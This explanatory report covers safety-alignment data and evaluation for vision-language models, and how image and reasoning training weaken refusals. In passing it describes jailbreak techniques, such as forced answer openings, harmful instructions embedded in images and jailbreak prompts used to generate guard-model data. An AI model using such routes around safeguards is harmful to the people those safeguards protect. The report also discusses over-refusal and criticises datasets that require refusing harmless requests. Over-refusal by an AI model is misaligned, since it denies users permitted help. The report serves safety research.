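# Safety-Alignment Data in the Post-Training of Vision-Language Models

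## What is safety-alignment data, and where does it enter a vision-language model's training?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to ask questions about photographs, read scanned forms, interpret charts and operate software from screenshots. A VLM is first pretrained on a very large body of data, from which it learns general patterns. Developers then sharpen its skills and turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training. Most post-training examples show the model how to do something useful. Safety-alignment data is a far smaller set of examples that shows the model which requests to refuse or redirect, and which to answer even though they look sensitive.

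*SafeGRPO* (2025) defines safety alignment as the effort to make a model's responses consistent with human values and responsible behavior. This definition doesn't specify whose values to use or how cautious the model should be. In practice, developers settle these questions when they write or select the example answers.

### The parts of a VLM

*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual design of a vision-language model, which combines an image encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder, a neural network, divides an image into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers describing its contents. The connector, which many papers call a projector, is a small network that converts those vectors into the form in which the language model receives words. The language model then processes the image vectors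 and the user's text as one sequence and generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In the Qwen 2.5 VL models, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the image vectors sit in the sequence like any other token.

*NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL* (2025) gives exact sizes for one such model. The model splits an image into up to twelve tiles of 512 by 512 pixels and adds a one-tile overview of the whole image. Each tile produces 1,024 vectors, which a compression step reduces to 256, so an image that uses all thirteen tiles takes up 3,328 positions in the sequence.

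In this design, a sentence on a shop sign reaches the language model as image vectors rather than typed text. If it learned to refuse harmful requests from typed examples alone, that behavior has to carry over to a kind of input that was absent from its refusal training.

Many developers add vision to a language model pretrained on text alone, according to *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026). Zong and colleagues observe that the language model has usually had safety training before developers attach a vision encoder, though later training on images can weaken the effect. For the model in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA instead started from a text-only base model rather than a finished assistant, and put vision, chat, safety and tool-use data into the same first round of fine-tuning. Some researchers train on text and images together from scratch, as in *Scaling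 Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026), so their models have no earlier text-only safety training to lose.

### Post-training in order

*20/20 Vision Language Models* (DatologyAI, 2026) divides VLM development into pretraining on images with text, supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning. Everything after pretraining counts as post-training. NVIDIA began training Nemotron Nano V2 VL with a preparatory step, in which it froze the encoder and language model and trained only the connector on about 2.2 million examples. It then trained all the parts.

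In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce given answers to given prompts. Training minimizes a loss, which *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (2026) states as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $x$ is the input (such as an image and a question), $y$ is the answer in the training data, and $|y|$ is that answer's length in tokens. $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigns to the answer's next token, given the input and the answer so far. The loss falls as the answer in the training data becomes more probable.

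The formula treats a refusal the same way as a chart reading. In a safety example, $x$ is a sensitive request and $y$ is the reply that the developers want. Dividing by $|y|$ makes a ten-word refusal count as much as a page of chart analysis. Other recipes treat length differently. For example, NVIDIA used a "square-averaging" scheme for Nemotron Nano V2 VL to avoid a bias toward short or long sequences.

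Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one marked, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. A safety pair might rank a polite refusal above a harmful answer, or a helpful answer above a needless refusal. Developers can train directly on stored pairs, as in direct preference optimization (DPO), or fit a reward model to people's choices and train against its scores, which is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A preference stage need not contain safety data. For the model in *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), NVIDIA sampled answers to vision tasks and labeled them as correct or incorrect.

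In reinforcement learning (RL) more generally, the model writes its own answers and a scoring rule rewards them. One widely used method, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

For a harmful request, a refusal might earn a reward of 1 and a harmful answer 0. If the model writes four answers and two are refusals, the refusals get an advantage of +1 and the harmful answers get −1. The update then makes refusals more likely and harmful answers less likely. For a math problem, the reward can come from an automatic check of the result. Safety is seldom as easy to check, so the reward is usually based on written rules or another model's judgment.

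In practice, developers reorder these stages or skip some. *InternVL3.5* (2025) starts with SFT, followed by preference training on stored answers and then RL on newly generated ones. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) puts a round of distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger one using only text, between SFT and RL. The *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) describes two supervised stages and no RL, so any safety data would have to go into SFT.

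Zong and colleagues distinguish two points at which safety data can enter supervised training. Mixed fine-tuning trains on safety data and the main task data together. Post-hoc fine-tuning is a short extra round of safety training on a finished model, usually with some ordinary data added so that the model does not learn to refuse too much. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) uses "safety fine-tuning" more broadly, for any adaptation with safety-oriented data that avoids full retraining, including changes to the image encoder or the language model alone.

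### Task data and safety-alignment data

Task data are the training examples that teach useful skills. Much of a VLM's task data is visual question answering (VQA), in which the model answers a text question about an image. One example might pair a photo of a bus timetable with the question "When does the last bus leave?" and the answer "23:40."

Function calling is the skill of producing structured requests, known as tool calls, that make outside software do something. Given the message "Remind me to water the plants at six this evening," the example answer might be `create_reminder(text="water the plants", time="18:00")`. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a text model, describes longer conversations in which the assistant has to work out which of several tools to use and how. Tools can also act on pictures, and the training data for Nemotron 3.5 Super include calls that crop,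 rotate or zoom into an image.

A safety-alignment example has the same format. It might pair an image of a neighbor's mailbox with the request "How can I read her letters without her noticing?" and a refusal explaining that the letters are private. A good dataset also contains benign contrast examples, which pair harmless requests that resemble harmful ones with helpful answers. The same mailbox could appear with "How do I fit a lock to this?" and full instructions. Without the second example, a model could fit the data by refusing whenever it detects a mailbox.

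NVIDIA gives a narrow purpose for its Nemotron-Cascade 2 safety examples, which is to teach the model to refuse unsafe inputs appropriately. For the text model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the company wrote an explicit response policy meant to keep answers safe, consistent and suited to the context. Such a policy can call for a warning or a partial answer when a flat refusal wouldn't be helpful. NVIDIA's published VLM mixtures combine safety examples with VQA and function-calling data.

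### How an input with an image can be harmful

The harm in a text-only prompt comes from its words, but adding an image creates more ways for a prompt to be harmful. Zong and colleagues distinguish two cases. In the first, the image itself contains harmful content, regardless of the text. In the second, a safe image comes with a harmful instruction about it. This report names two further cases separately because they require different abilities from the model. The examples below are invented and mild.

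| Kind of input | Image | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful image | A cartoon that mocks people who stutter | "Write another joke in this style." |
| Harmful request about a harmless image | A bicycle outside a café | "How could I take this without the owner noticing?" |
| Harmful words inside an image | A handwritten note: "Write a cruel message to my classmate" | "Do what the note asks." |
| Combined harm | A frozen pond with cracks in the ice | "Suggest a running game for my kids to play here." |

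The model must recognize what the cartoon depicts. The bicycle example requires less visual understanding because the typed words already reveal the intent. For the note, the model must read the writing and treat it with the same caution as a typed request.

The pond is an example of combined harm, in which an image and text are harmless separately but harmful together. A filter that checked the photograph and the sentence separately would have no reason to block either. Refusal would also be a poor answer, because the parent needs a warning about the ice and perhaps an idea for a game somewhere else. Combined harm can also be deliberate. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) includes a test in which the unsafe intent becomes clear only when the model combines evidence from the image and the text.

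### How researchers score safety

The standard measure is attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing. Lower is safer. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *MM-SafetyBench*, define it with an indicator $I$ that equals 1 when a response engages with the harmful request $Q_i$ and 0 otherwise. Written as a sum over a test set $D$, it is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|} I(Q_i)$$

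An irrelevant reply scores 0, just as a refusal does, so a model can look safe only because it misread the text in a picture and described the background color instead. Liu and colleagues therefore also report a refusal rate, the share of responses to harmful requests that begin with a refusal. If a model receives 100 harmful requests, answers 20, refuses 50 and gives irrelevant replies to 30, its ASR is 20% and its refusal rate is 50%. A weak model can have both a low ASR and a low refusal rate, and it could become less safe if it later gets better at reading.

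The attack success rate (ASR) also depends on what counts as "unsafe". On political topics, Liu and colleagues count a response as safe only if it expresses no opinion. On legal, financial and health questions, they require a disclaimer and a risk warning. A sensible answer about a headache could count as a successful attack if it lacks either one, so an ASR averaged over all topics is hard to interpret as a rate of serious harm.

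Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, and researchers report it as the share of harmless test requests that a model refuses. *MOSSBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) counts any direct attempt at an answer as compliance, even a wrong one, and general guidance that avoids the question as a refusal. Human raters using these criteria agreed on 97.8% of cases.

The simplest way to decide whether a reply is a refusal is to search it for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot." This is fast and repeatable, but it counts refusals in unusual words as harmful and replies that apologize and then comply as safe. Because of such errors, Zong and colleagues use phrase matching for their main scores but also check replies with Llama-Guard. Llama-Guard is a guard model, a separate classifier that labels prompts, images or answers as safe or unsafe.

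The alternative is a judge model, which assesses the content of the reply. The judge can be a guard model or a general-purpose model with instructions. Liu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 and found its verdicts comparable to those of three engineers. *SafeBench* (2024) uses several language models that deliberate as a jury. Judge models are better suited than phrase lists to replies that mix caution with compliance, but they also make mistakes, which are hard to measure for image inputs. NVIDIA notes in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) that few public test sets have safety labels on answers to such inputs.

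In *VisuoAlign* (2025), ASR stands for "alignment safety rate" rather than "attack success rate," and higher is better. Zong and colleagues apply attack success rate to harmless questions too, where a high value means that the model answers as it should. In *MME-Safety* (2026), Shi, Lyu and colleagues object to relying on any single number, and separately assess whether a response is reliable, how much risk it exposes and how consistent the model's defensive behavior is.

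### Four benchmarks

MM-SafetyBench contains 5,040 image-text pairs in 13 scenarios and tests whether a model answers harmful requests paired with a related picture. FigStep tests whether a model follows a harmful instruction written in the image.

The VLGuard test set, from Zong and colleagues, has 1,000 images and tests whether a model refuses to respond to harmful images and to harmful requests about safe images. Another subset pairs safe images with safe requests to check whether the model remains helpful.

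MOSSBench tests over-refusal with 300 harmless requests about images that might trigger a refusal. Some images contain an alarming but irrelevant object, such as a model dinosaur in a zoo exhibit. Others show harm in order to oppose it, as an anti-violence poster does. The rest could be read in a sinister but unlikely way. In one, a girl holds a parrot and the user asks whether it is safe to "put it in a cage."

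## Does training on ordinary image tasks weaken a model's safety?

Training on ordinary image tasks often weakens a model's safety, but the size of the effect varies widely between models and between tests. Researchers first measured the effect on VLMs from 2023, which developers built by adding vision to chat models that already refused many harmful requests.

### Comparing VLMs with the language models inside them

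Zong and colleagues sent the same text-only prompts to VLMs and to the language models they were built from, so any difference in the answers had to come from the training in between. They used AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful instructions, and repeated it with an added demand that each answer open with "Absolutely, here's". They also used XSTest, which has 200 unsafe questions and 250 harmless ones that sound unsafe, such as how to shoot a photo.

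| Model | AdvBench, ASR | AdvBench with forced opening, ASR | XSTest unsafe questions, ASR | XSTest harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-v1.5-7B (language model) | 3.28% | 69.42% | 9.5% | 74.0% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, built on it | 6.45% | 78.27% | 26.5% | 91.2% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, retrained on cleaned data | 5.77% | 73.27% | 22.5% | 83.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat (language model) | 0% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 68.4% |
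| MiniGPT-v2, built on it | 19.04% | 22.5% | 16.5% | 88.8% |

LLaVA answered 53 of the unsafe XSTest questions, while Vicuna had answered 19. It also answered more of the harmless ones, so some of the caution it lost was needless. Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, also found damage to safety when they compared public VLMs with the language models they were built on. They tested the models in eight scenarios with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

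These figures are out of date and a poor guide to how often a current VLM answers harmful requests. Research into the causes remains more relevant. Image training may overwrite the earlier safety training, which researchers call forgetting. The task data may contain harmful examples that teach the model to comply. Alternatively, the safety training may survive but fail to take effect when an image is present, because images produce different internal states from text.

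### Harmful examples in the task data

Zong and colleagues ran the guard model Llama-Guard over LLaVA's training data, and it flagged 247 examples, including sexual material, insults aimed at particular religions and jailbreak prompts. The team removed these examples and trained the model again.

Cleaning the data only partly restored safety. LLaVA-v1.5-7B recovered 4 of the 17 percentage points it had lost on the unsafe XSTest questions. The larger 13B model recovered almost completely on that test, answering 6.5% of the questions, compared with 5.5% for its language model. With the forced opening, however, it complied with 63% of AdvBench requests, compared with 50% for the language model. The flagged examples did more damage under LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The LoRA version of the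 7B model answered 31% of the unsafe XSTest questions before cleaning and 21.5% after, about the same as the fully fine-tuned version after cleaning.

Partial recovery doesn't prove forgetting, because a filter that misses harmful examples would produce the same pattern. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, filtered more thoroughly. They checked the text with a newer Llama-Guard and the pictures with a detector for explicit images, and removed any example that either one flagged. After they trained Llama 2 Chat on the remaining data, its average ASR on two text-only benchmarks still rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, while its general language ability barely changed. This filter surely missed some harmful examples too, but they would need to have a very strong effect to explain a rise of 44 points.

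Lee and colleagues also looked at where in the network the change happened. Earlier work had identified layers 6 to 14 as important for recognizing and refusing harmful requests. After image training, the internal states in those layers had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the originals (1 would mean they pointed in the same direction). Freezing these layers during image training reduced the loss of safety. Safety still declined when they froze layers 15 to 31, which had changed even more. This is fairly good evidence that forgetting occurs, at least for typed requests. On requests with images, freezing layers 6 to 14 improved safety only modestly.

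Deleting bad examples stops the task data from teaching the model to comply with harmful requests, but it adds no refusals, and nearly every remaining example still trains the model to answer. Zong and colleagues took this as a reason to add explicit safety data, and built VLGuard to provide it.

It also matters which training stage contains the harmful content. In *Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets*, Kanjula, Guthikonda and colleagues (2025) removed 7,531 of the 558,000 image-caption pairs in LLaVA's pretraining data after classifiers flagged the picture or the caption. They did not retrain a model, so their work doesn't show whether the cleaning makes LLaVA safer. Any gain is likely to be small, because LLaVA's language model stays frozen while the connector trains on these pairs, so toxic captions at that stage could not have overwritten its refusals.

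Larger amounts of harmful data clearly weaken a model's safety. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 4B on photographs of faces, with racist stereotypes as the answers. They asked the model ordinary questions about unrelated photographs and had a judge model score the worst of three answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for worse behavior. Fine-tuning raised the average score from 1.4 to 70.7. On unrelated questions without images, the average reached only 41.2. In a run with a much smaller LoRA, the scores were 39.1 with images and 1.2 without, so testing that model on text alone would have revealed almost no problem.

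Gulati and Raval also report a score of 39.1 when only 10% of the training examples were harmful. The score and its margin of error both match the small-LoRA result to two decimal places, which is an odd coincidence and a reason to treat the score with some caution.

### The same model with and without an image

In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of an image by keeping the weights fixed and changing the input. Comparing a VLM with its original language model can't isolate that effect, because the weights differ. They used 1,110 malicious requests from the VLSafe dataset, each with a harmless photograph that the model didn't need in order to answer. They then added noise to the photograph, replaced it with a blank image or a written caption, or removed it. The table gives the share of unsafe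 answers.

| Input | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | LLaVA-v1.5-13B | ShareGPT4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request with original photograph | 61.5% | 31.8% | 57.1% |
| Request with blank image | 56.9% | 38.5% | 52.4% |
| Request with noisy photograph | 57.2% | 32.9% | 55.3% |
| Request with caption | 5.5% | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Request alone | 1.9% | 0.7% | 4.1% |

The remaining explanation for the gap between results for the request with a blank image and the request alone is the presence of image vectors in the sequence, whatever they depict. Forgetting can't explain the gap because the same weights produced both results, and harmful image content can't explain it because a blank image has none. The caption also conveys much of the photograph's meaning but has little effect on safety.

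The experiment does not rule out forgetting as another cause. Liu, Shang and colleagues treat the text-only results as a test of the language model backbone, but that backbone had already been trained on images, and they did not test the original Vicuna for comparison. The gap was also smaller on a second dataset of jailbreak prompts, where LLaVA-v1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 21.5% of the prompts with a photograph and 12.7% without one.

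Their explanation is that an image shifts the model's hidden states (the vectors it computes at each layer) away from the region in which the language model learned to refuse. They tested this by moving the states back:

$$h^* = h_o + \alpha\,(h_t - h_c)$$

Here $h_o$ is the hidden state for the request with its real image, $h_t$ is the state for the request alone, and $h_c$ is the state for the request with a meaningless image. The difference $h_t - h_c$ estimates the shift caused merely by having an image, and $\alpha$ sets how much of it to undo. With no further training, this correction cut unsafe answers on the original VLSafe inputs from 61.5% to 3.2% for LLaVA-v1.5-7B. Scores on two ordinary image benchmarks fell by about two points. Since the correction restored refusals without changing the weights, the ability to refuse must still have been in them.

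Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* that images shifted the hidden states of LLaVA-v1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4 toward the "safe" side. A linear classifier trained on the hidden states to tell harmful from harmless requests was right about 90% of the time on text and 65% on requests with images. A classifier trained on the text states labeled about 70% of the harmful requests with images as safe. The further an image moved the states toward the "safe" side, the more often the attack worked.

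*The VLLM Safety Paradox* (2024) goes furthest in rejecting the forgetting account. It attributes the weakness to visual input "rather than issues related to catastrophic forgetting or fine-tuning", because the hidden states of three VLMs still separated safe from unsafe text. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the rise to 54.4% that Lee and colleagues measured on text alone. Both measurements can be right, though, because a model's hidden states can still distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one after the model has become more likely to answer both. So forgetting and representation shift can operate together, and probably did in the older LLaVA models.

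The shift may begin before anyone fine-tunes the language model. Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, measured the distance between image and text vectors in a handful of VLMs and found that the gap already existed after connector training. Its size at that point correlated at 0.78 with the share of unsafe answers after fine-tuning. A correlation over so few models proves little, so the experiment that followed is more useful. They added a term to the connector's training loss:

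$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}} + \alpha\,\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\sum_{b=1}^{n}\left\lVert f^v_a - f^t_b\right\rVert_2^2$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}}$ is the ordinary captioning loss. The second term is the average squared distance between the $m$ image vectors $f^v_a$ and the $n$ text vectors $f^t_b$ of the same example, and the weight $\alpha$ keeps it from dominating the first term. Training with the combined loss lowered LLaVA-v1.5's rate of unsafe answers by up to 16.3% without using any safety examples.

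### Do current models still have the problem?

The blank-image effect has mostly disappeared in recent VLMs. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them on 472 harmful requests with no image, a blank image, a harmless image or a harmful image. In seven of the ten, a blank image changed the refusal rate by less than four percentage points. The largest fall was 7.4 points, from 79.2% to 71.8% in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, compared with a 55-point gap in LLaVA-v1.5-7B.

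Adding an image to a request does not always make a model more likely to comply. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 90.7% of the requests without an image and 76.9% with a harmful image. Qwen3-VL-2B was more cautious with any kind of image, refusing 85.6% of the requests without one and 95.6% with a blank one.

An earlier experiment in *Think in Safety* (Lou, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced images with written descriptions and had mixed results. Qwen2.5-VL-7B became safer, with its attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench falling from 66.5% to 48.2%, but Llama 3.2 Vision 11B became less safe, with its rate rising from 38.5% to 58.5%.

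Current models are still weak when the typed request doesn't reveal the harm. Li, Zhang and colleagues paired harmful pictures with a neutral request to list the steps of the activity shown. Refusal rates ranged from 10.4% in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking to 93.4% in Qwen3.5-9B. Every model refused more often when the harmful content was written out in the image instead. These models' refusals seem to depend more on text, whether typed or read from the picture, than on what the picture shows. The study doesn't measure forgetting, because it didn't include the language models that some of the VLMs were built from.

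### Harmless image training after safety training

After a VLM has been aligned, its developer or a customer may train it on new tasks. Wang, Che and colleagues (2025) reproduced this situation in *Harmonious Parameter Adaptation in Continual Visual Instruction Tuning for Safety-Aligned MLLMs*. They first gave LLaVA-v1.5-7B safety training with images, which lowered its mean ASR across three test sets to 2.86%. They then fine-tuned it on six ordinary datasets in turn, covering driving scenes, object recognition, captioning, finance, science questions and reading text in photographs.

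After the sixth, the mean ASR was 42.56%. Most of the increase came from harmful requests about safe images, where ASR rose from 0.18% to 76.88%, while ASR on harmful images reached 25.34%. Clean task data was therefore enough to undo much of the safety training. Adding harmful examples to the task data at a rate of 0.1% raised the mean further, to 58.22%.

Much of the loss of safety was avoidable. After each task, Wang and colleagues restored 5% to 15% of each layer's weights from the previous version of the model, chosen mainly for their importance to safety. They also adjusted the remaining updates to disturb earlier learning less. With the clean task data, this kept the mean ASR at 4.75%, and the model retained more of its earlier task skills. The method needed only eight safety examples, with refusals generated by the aligned model itself.

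The base model here is old, and a current VLM with more extensive safety training might hold up better. But the finding agrees with work on text models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews several studies in which harmless fine-tuning data weakened a language model's guardrails. In one of them, examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tended to weaken them the most. Anyone who fine-tunes an aligned VLM has good reason to repeat the safety tests afterward, even if the new data is harmless.

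### Training for visual reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers usually make them by training an existing VLM further on worked solutions or with reinforcement learning. *SafeMLRM* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared five reasoning models with their base VLMs and found an average attack success rate (ASR) of 59.52% for the reasoning models, against 28.22% for the base models. The paper calls this loss of safety the "reasoning tax."

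Lou and colleagues found a smaller effect. Across seven pairs of models and three jailbreak benchmarks, ASR rose by an average of 11.5 points, but individual results varied widely. LLaVA-CoT's ASR rose by 28 to 34 points on every benchmark. The ASR of MM-Eureka, built on InternVL2.5-8B, hardly changed on two benchmarks and fell by 3 points on the third. Fang and colleagues tested a version of MM-Eureka built on Qwen2.5-VL, and its answers to plainly harmful requests were much more harmful than its base model's. The same reasoning recipe may therefore weaken safety more on one base model than on another.

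The choice of test makes as much difference. Lou and colleagues found a failure rate on MM-SafetyBench of 66.5% for Qwen2.5-VL and 79.6% for R1-Onevision, a reasoning model made from it. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) reports a larger rise on another benchmark, HADES, from 19.13% to 69.07%. The base model was already failing most of MM-SafetyBench, which left less room for it to get worse.

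Fang and colleagues report that reasoning training made Mulberry-Llama safer on plain text requests. But when they hid the harmful request in an MM-SafetyBench image, its answers became more harmful in nine of ten scenarios. Lou and colleagues likewise measured a 26-point rise in attack success rate on that benchmark.

Reasoning can also improve safety. On SIUO, a benchmark that requires a model to spot risks by considering image and text together, Kimi-VL-Thinking scored 35.9% for safety against 25.0% for its base model, even though it became easier to jailbreak. R1-Onevision lost 12.6 points on the same test. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that the newer Qwen3.5-9B and its thinking variant refused openly harmful requests with harmful images at nearly the same rate, 98.1% and 97.5%. But on the neutral request about harmful pictures, the thinking variant refused only 50.8% of the time, against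 93.4% for the standard model.

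## What do safety examples with images contain?

A supervised safety example contains an image, an instruction about it, an answer and usually a harm category. Dataset builders use the category to count the examples of each kind of harm and to break down test results, but it is normally not used in fine-tuning.

The example below is invented. It follows the format of VLGuard, the dataset from Zong and colleagues.

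| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Image | A man in a blue cap walking a dog past a bakery |
| Instruction | "Work out who this man is and where he lives." |
| Answer | "I'm sorry, but I can't help identify him or find his home. He is a private person, and sharing his address could put him at risk." |
| Harm category | Privacy (personal data) |

### Building VLGuard

Zong and colleagues took their 2,000 training images from five existing research datasets. Nearly half came from Privacy Alert, a collection of Flickr photographs labeled by whether they are safe to make public. The rest were 500 hateful memes, 300 pictures of potentially harmful objects such as weapons and cigarettes, 200 misleading online advertisements, and 100 political memes. The team drew on OpenAI's usage policies and Meta's responsible use guide for the harm categories.

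GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model at the time, then wrote all the instructions and answers. The team gave it the same prompt for every image, which set out this procedure:

1. Decide whether the image is harmful.
2. If it is, choose a category and subcategory, write one instruction about the image, refuse that instruction and explain why.
3. If it isn't, write a safe question with a helpful answer, and a question that OpenAI's policy forbids answering, with a refusal and an explanation.

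GPT-4V would presumably classify the photograph of the man with the dog as harmless and go to step 3. It might first write the question "What breed is the dog?" and the answer "It looks like a border collie," then the request to identify the man and the refusal shown above. Both pairs would go into the training set with the same photograph.

An advertisement claiming that a spoonful of salt cures migraines would go to step 2 instead. GPT-4V might classify it as medical advice, write the instruction "Tell me how to follow this treatment," and refuse because the advertisement is not a reliable source. This image would not be paired with a helpful answer.

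The paper's main text gives 977 harmful and 1,023 harmless training images. With one pair per harmful image and two per harmless image, that would make 3,023 pairs. An appendix table swaps the two figures, and its subcategory counts do add up to 1,023 harmful images, which would make 2,977 pairs. Either way, there are about 3,000 pairs, and about a third of the answers are helpful ones.

To check quality, one author judged 100 images without knowing GPT-4V's verdicts, and the two sets of judgments mostly matched. This check covered only the decision in step 1, not whether the refusals gave good reasons or the helpful answers were correct.

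### More combinations in HoliSafe

*HoliSafe* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes five combinations of safe and unsafe images and text, and its 10,215 training pairs cover all five. By the paper's count, VLGuard covers three, leaving out harmless questions about harmful images and pairs in which a safe image and safe text are harmful together.

| Image | Text | Together | Answer | Training pairs |
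|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Safe | Helpful | 2,199 |
| Safe | Safe | Harmful | Refusal | 1,261 |
| Safe | Harmful | Harmful | Refusal | 2,143 |
| Harmful | Safe | Harmful | Refusal | 2,532 |
| Harmful | Harmful | Harmful | Refusal | 2,080 |

The full dataset, including its test set, has 6,689 images. About 64% are real images from the training sets of VLGuard and two other safety collections. Image generators produced the other 2,382, mainly for topics such as exposed personal data and medical advice, where real pictures can raise privacy problems.

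People did more of the labeling for these images than for VLGuard's. Seven researchers checked each image's category and corrected mistakes, GPT-4o checked the result, and a researcher settled any remaining disagreement. The researchers also labeled each image as safe or unsafe, separately from its topic. For example, a wheelchair symbol belongs to the topic of disability discrimination but is safe. GPT-4o then wrote the instructions and answers.

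Lee and colleagues use the image labels to train a small classifier, the visual guard module, which they attach to the VLM. The classifier combines the VLM's image vectors into one and predicts which category of harm the image shows, if any. The same examples also train the VLM to answer.

HoliSafe's rules required GPT-4o to refuse even harmless questions about unsafe images. One test example pairs an identity card in the name of "Alice Q. Sample" with a question about the card's features. The correct response under these rules is a refusal, which would be odd from a model that people use to read forms. The rules also required a refusal for combined harm, even in cases like the frozen pond, where a warning would be more useful.

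### Data for guard models

An assistant's training data needs good answers to copy, while a guard model's must include bad answers as well.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built *SafeAtlas-VL*, a collection for guard models whose full set has 1,503,284 training instances on 746,895 images. The public release has 1,000,000 annotations on 594,487 images, and researchers must agree to conditions to download it. An annotation is a single judgment about an image, a request or a response, so the total isn't directly comparable with VLGuard's 3,000 instruction-answer pairs.

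The team started with 211 million images from the web and 26.8 million from image generators. With the help of language models, it wrote more than 8,480 short texts describing risky subjects and scenes. It then used CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text, to select images that matched one of these texts. Several VLMs wrote requests about the selected images and responses to those requests. Because VLMs often refuse to write harmful text, the team used jailbreak prompts to get some of the requests and responses.

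The collection is risky to use directly as training data for an assistant because some of its responses are harmful by design. A model that learned to reproduce all of them would learn to comply with harmful requests, so a developer would first have to pick out the good answers.

Wang and colleagues used three guard models to label requests and responses. Qwen3Guard outputs one of three labels, and GuardReasoner-VL and Llama Guard 4 each output one of two, which gives 12 possible combinations. The team grouped these into five levels, from "safe core," where all three models label the text safe, to "unsafe core," where all three label it unsafe. The levels in between cover different kinds of disagreement.

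Qwen3Guard reads only text, so it cannot detect the harm when a request sounds innocent and only the picture makes it harmful. Such a request is unlikely to reach the "unsafe core" level, however dangerous it is.

Human reviewers judged 94.3% of 4,500 sampled instances to be correct. In a more demanding test, five annotators assigned levels to another 600 instances themselves. The dataset's label matched their most common choice for only 52.5% of these instances, but was within one level for 83.8%. The labels are therefore much more reliable for separating clear cases than for placing borderline ones.

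The choice of model also matters when developers clean training data, because different models could remove quite different images. *LlavaGuard* (2024) reports that its guard model for images, also called LlavaGuard, flagged about 20,000 of the 1.3 million pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection for training image classifiers. The general-purpose model LLaVA flagged about 23,000, but these included only 22% of the pictures that LlavaGuard had flagged.

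### Harm categories

Most safety datasets sort their examples with a taxonomy, a list of harm categories that often has subcategories. VLGuard has four categories (privacy, risky behavior, deception and hateful speech) and nine subcategories. HoliSafe has seven categories and 18 subcategories, and SafeAtlas-VL has 15 and 55. *SPA-VL* (2025), a dataset of 100,788 preference pairs, has 13 and 53.

A dataset can list many categories of harm but have few examples of some. *ContraSafe-VL* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has 9,791 examples of violence and physical harm but only 103 of plagiarism and other intellectual property problems. HoliSafe's harassment subcategory has 61 images. A model may learn little about a category from so few examples.

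The lists also cover different harms. VLGuard, for example, has a subcategory for political content that HoliSafe lacks. To compare its classifier with existing guard models, HoliSafe had to convert all their labels to the three categories of Google's ShieldGemma 2, and only 748 test examples fit those categories.

Even a detailed definition can leave a case unclear. Under HoliSafe's rules, an image that contains the word "suicide" is unsafe, but content that promotes suicide prevention is safe. A crisis-line poster could fit both descriptions, and someone who photographs it to ask about the line's opening hours needs an answer.

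### Refuse, explain or redirect?

A bare refusal to follow the salt advertisement would be "I can't help with that." A refusal with a reason might add that salt is not a proven cure for migraines and that too much can be harmful. An answer that redirects the user could also suggest asking a pharmacist and offer to list common migraine triggers.

VLGuard and HoliSafe both contain refusals that give reasons. HoliSafe's prompt set a length of 100 to 200 words and required each refusal to open with "I'm sorry" or "I can't assist." Fixed openings make refusals easy to recognize, but they also make phrase-matching tests less informative, because a model can score well by learning when to produce the opening, even if its explanation is poor.

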